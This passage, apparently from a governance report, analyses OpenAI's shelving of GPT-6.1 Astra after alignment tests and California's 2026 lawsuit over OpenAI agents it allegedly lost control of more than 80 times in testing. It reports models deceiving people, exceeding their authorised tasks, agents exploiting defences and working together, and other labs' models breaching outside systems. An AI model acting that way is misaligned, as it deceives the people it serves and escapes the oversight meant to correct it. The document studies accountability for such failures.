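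OpenAI released Astra in early September, less than two months after it disclosed the attack. The safety committee has the final say on such releases, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. The committee presumably approved Astra, though Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents.

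Later that month OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model deceived people more often and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

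OpenAI's decision to give up the release is some of the strongest evidence that it will accept a commercial loss for safety. The product was nearly finished, and OpenAI had strong competitors and plans to sell shares to the public. The decision concerned a fault in the model itself, unlike the dispute that led to Altman's firing, and neither staff nor investors publicly revolted.

It is less clear that the legal structure led to the decision. The company's safety chief gave the public explanation, and nothing published shows whether the committee ordered the decision, approved it or was only told about it. An ordinary company could also have made the same choice for business reasons. Bonta's office had announced an investigation of the July attack earlier in September, and customers might well have avoided a model that exceeded its instructions.

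### California's lawsuit

When California Attorney General Bonta accepted the restructuring, he said his office had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). On 16 November 2026 he sued both the PBC and the Foundation.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had such tests under control. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over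 alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Bonta relies on two laws that apply to any business. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices, and public nuisance law lets the state stop conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares. The complaint's caption cites only these laws, and its opening pages do not mention the 2025 memorandum or the duty to consider only the mission. Bonta could still use the memorandum as evidence, for instance to show what OpenAI had promised.

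These claims have an advantage over a suit about directors' duties. Courts defer to directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest, but a company can create a public nuisance even if its directors acted in good faith. California could have brought much the same case if OpenAI had been an ordinary corporation with no stated purpose.

The memorandum also seems to have helped little in getting information. It promises the attorney general "timely information" at regular meetings, but Bonta still had to issue subpoenas, and he complains that OpenAI answered them with "just a smattering" of public material, its own blog posts and redacted messages.

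The state wants a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices, which matters more for safety than any penalties. It also wants any profits from the alleged violations and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in penalties together, which would not deter a company of this size. The total could be much larger if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI had misled.

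OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI also announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, including METR, would assess its models and monitoring systems from inside the company.

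Pusateri is right that other companies have had similar problems. Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case more serious because the agents found unknown weaknesses in OpenAI's own defences and worked together, whereas the other two incidents began with test environments that a contractor had misconfigured. The outside assessments are an improvement if the assessors can publish what they find. But OpenAI allowed them only after the attack, and neither Delaware's PBC law nor the memorandum requires them.

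Bonta could still sue over the memorandum itself. He would probably have to show what the directors knew before 7 July, whether they treated the restart of the tests as a safety decision and, if so, what they weighed. Their minutes and the committee's records would then become evidence, and a judge would have to decide for the first time what it means for a company's directors to consider only its mission.
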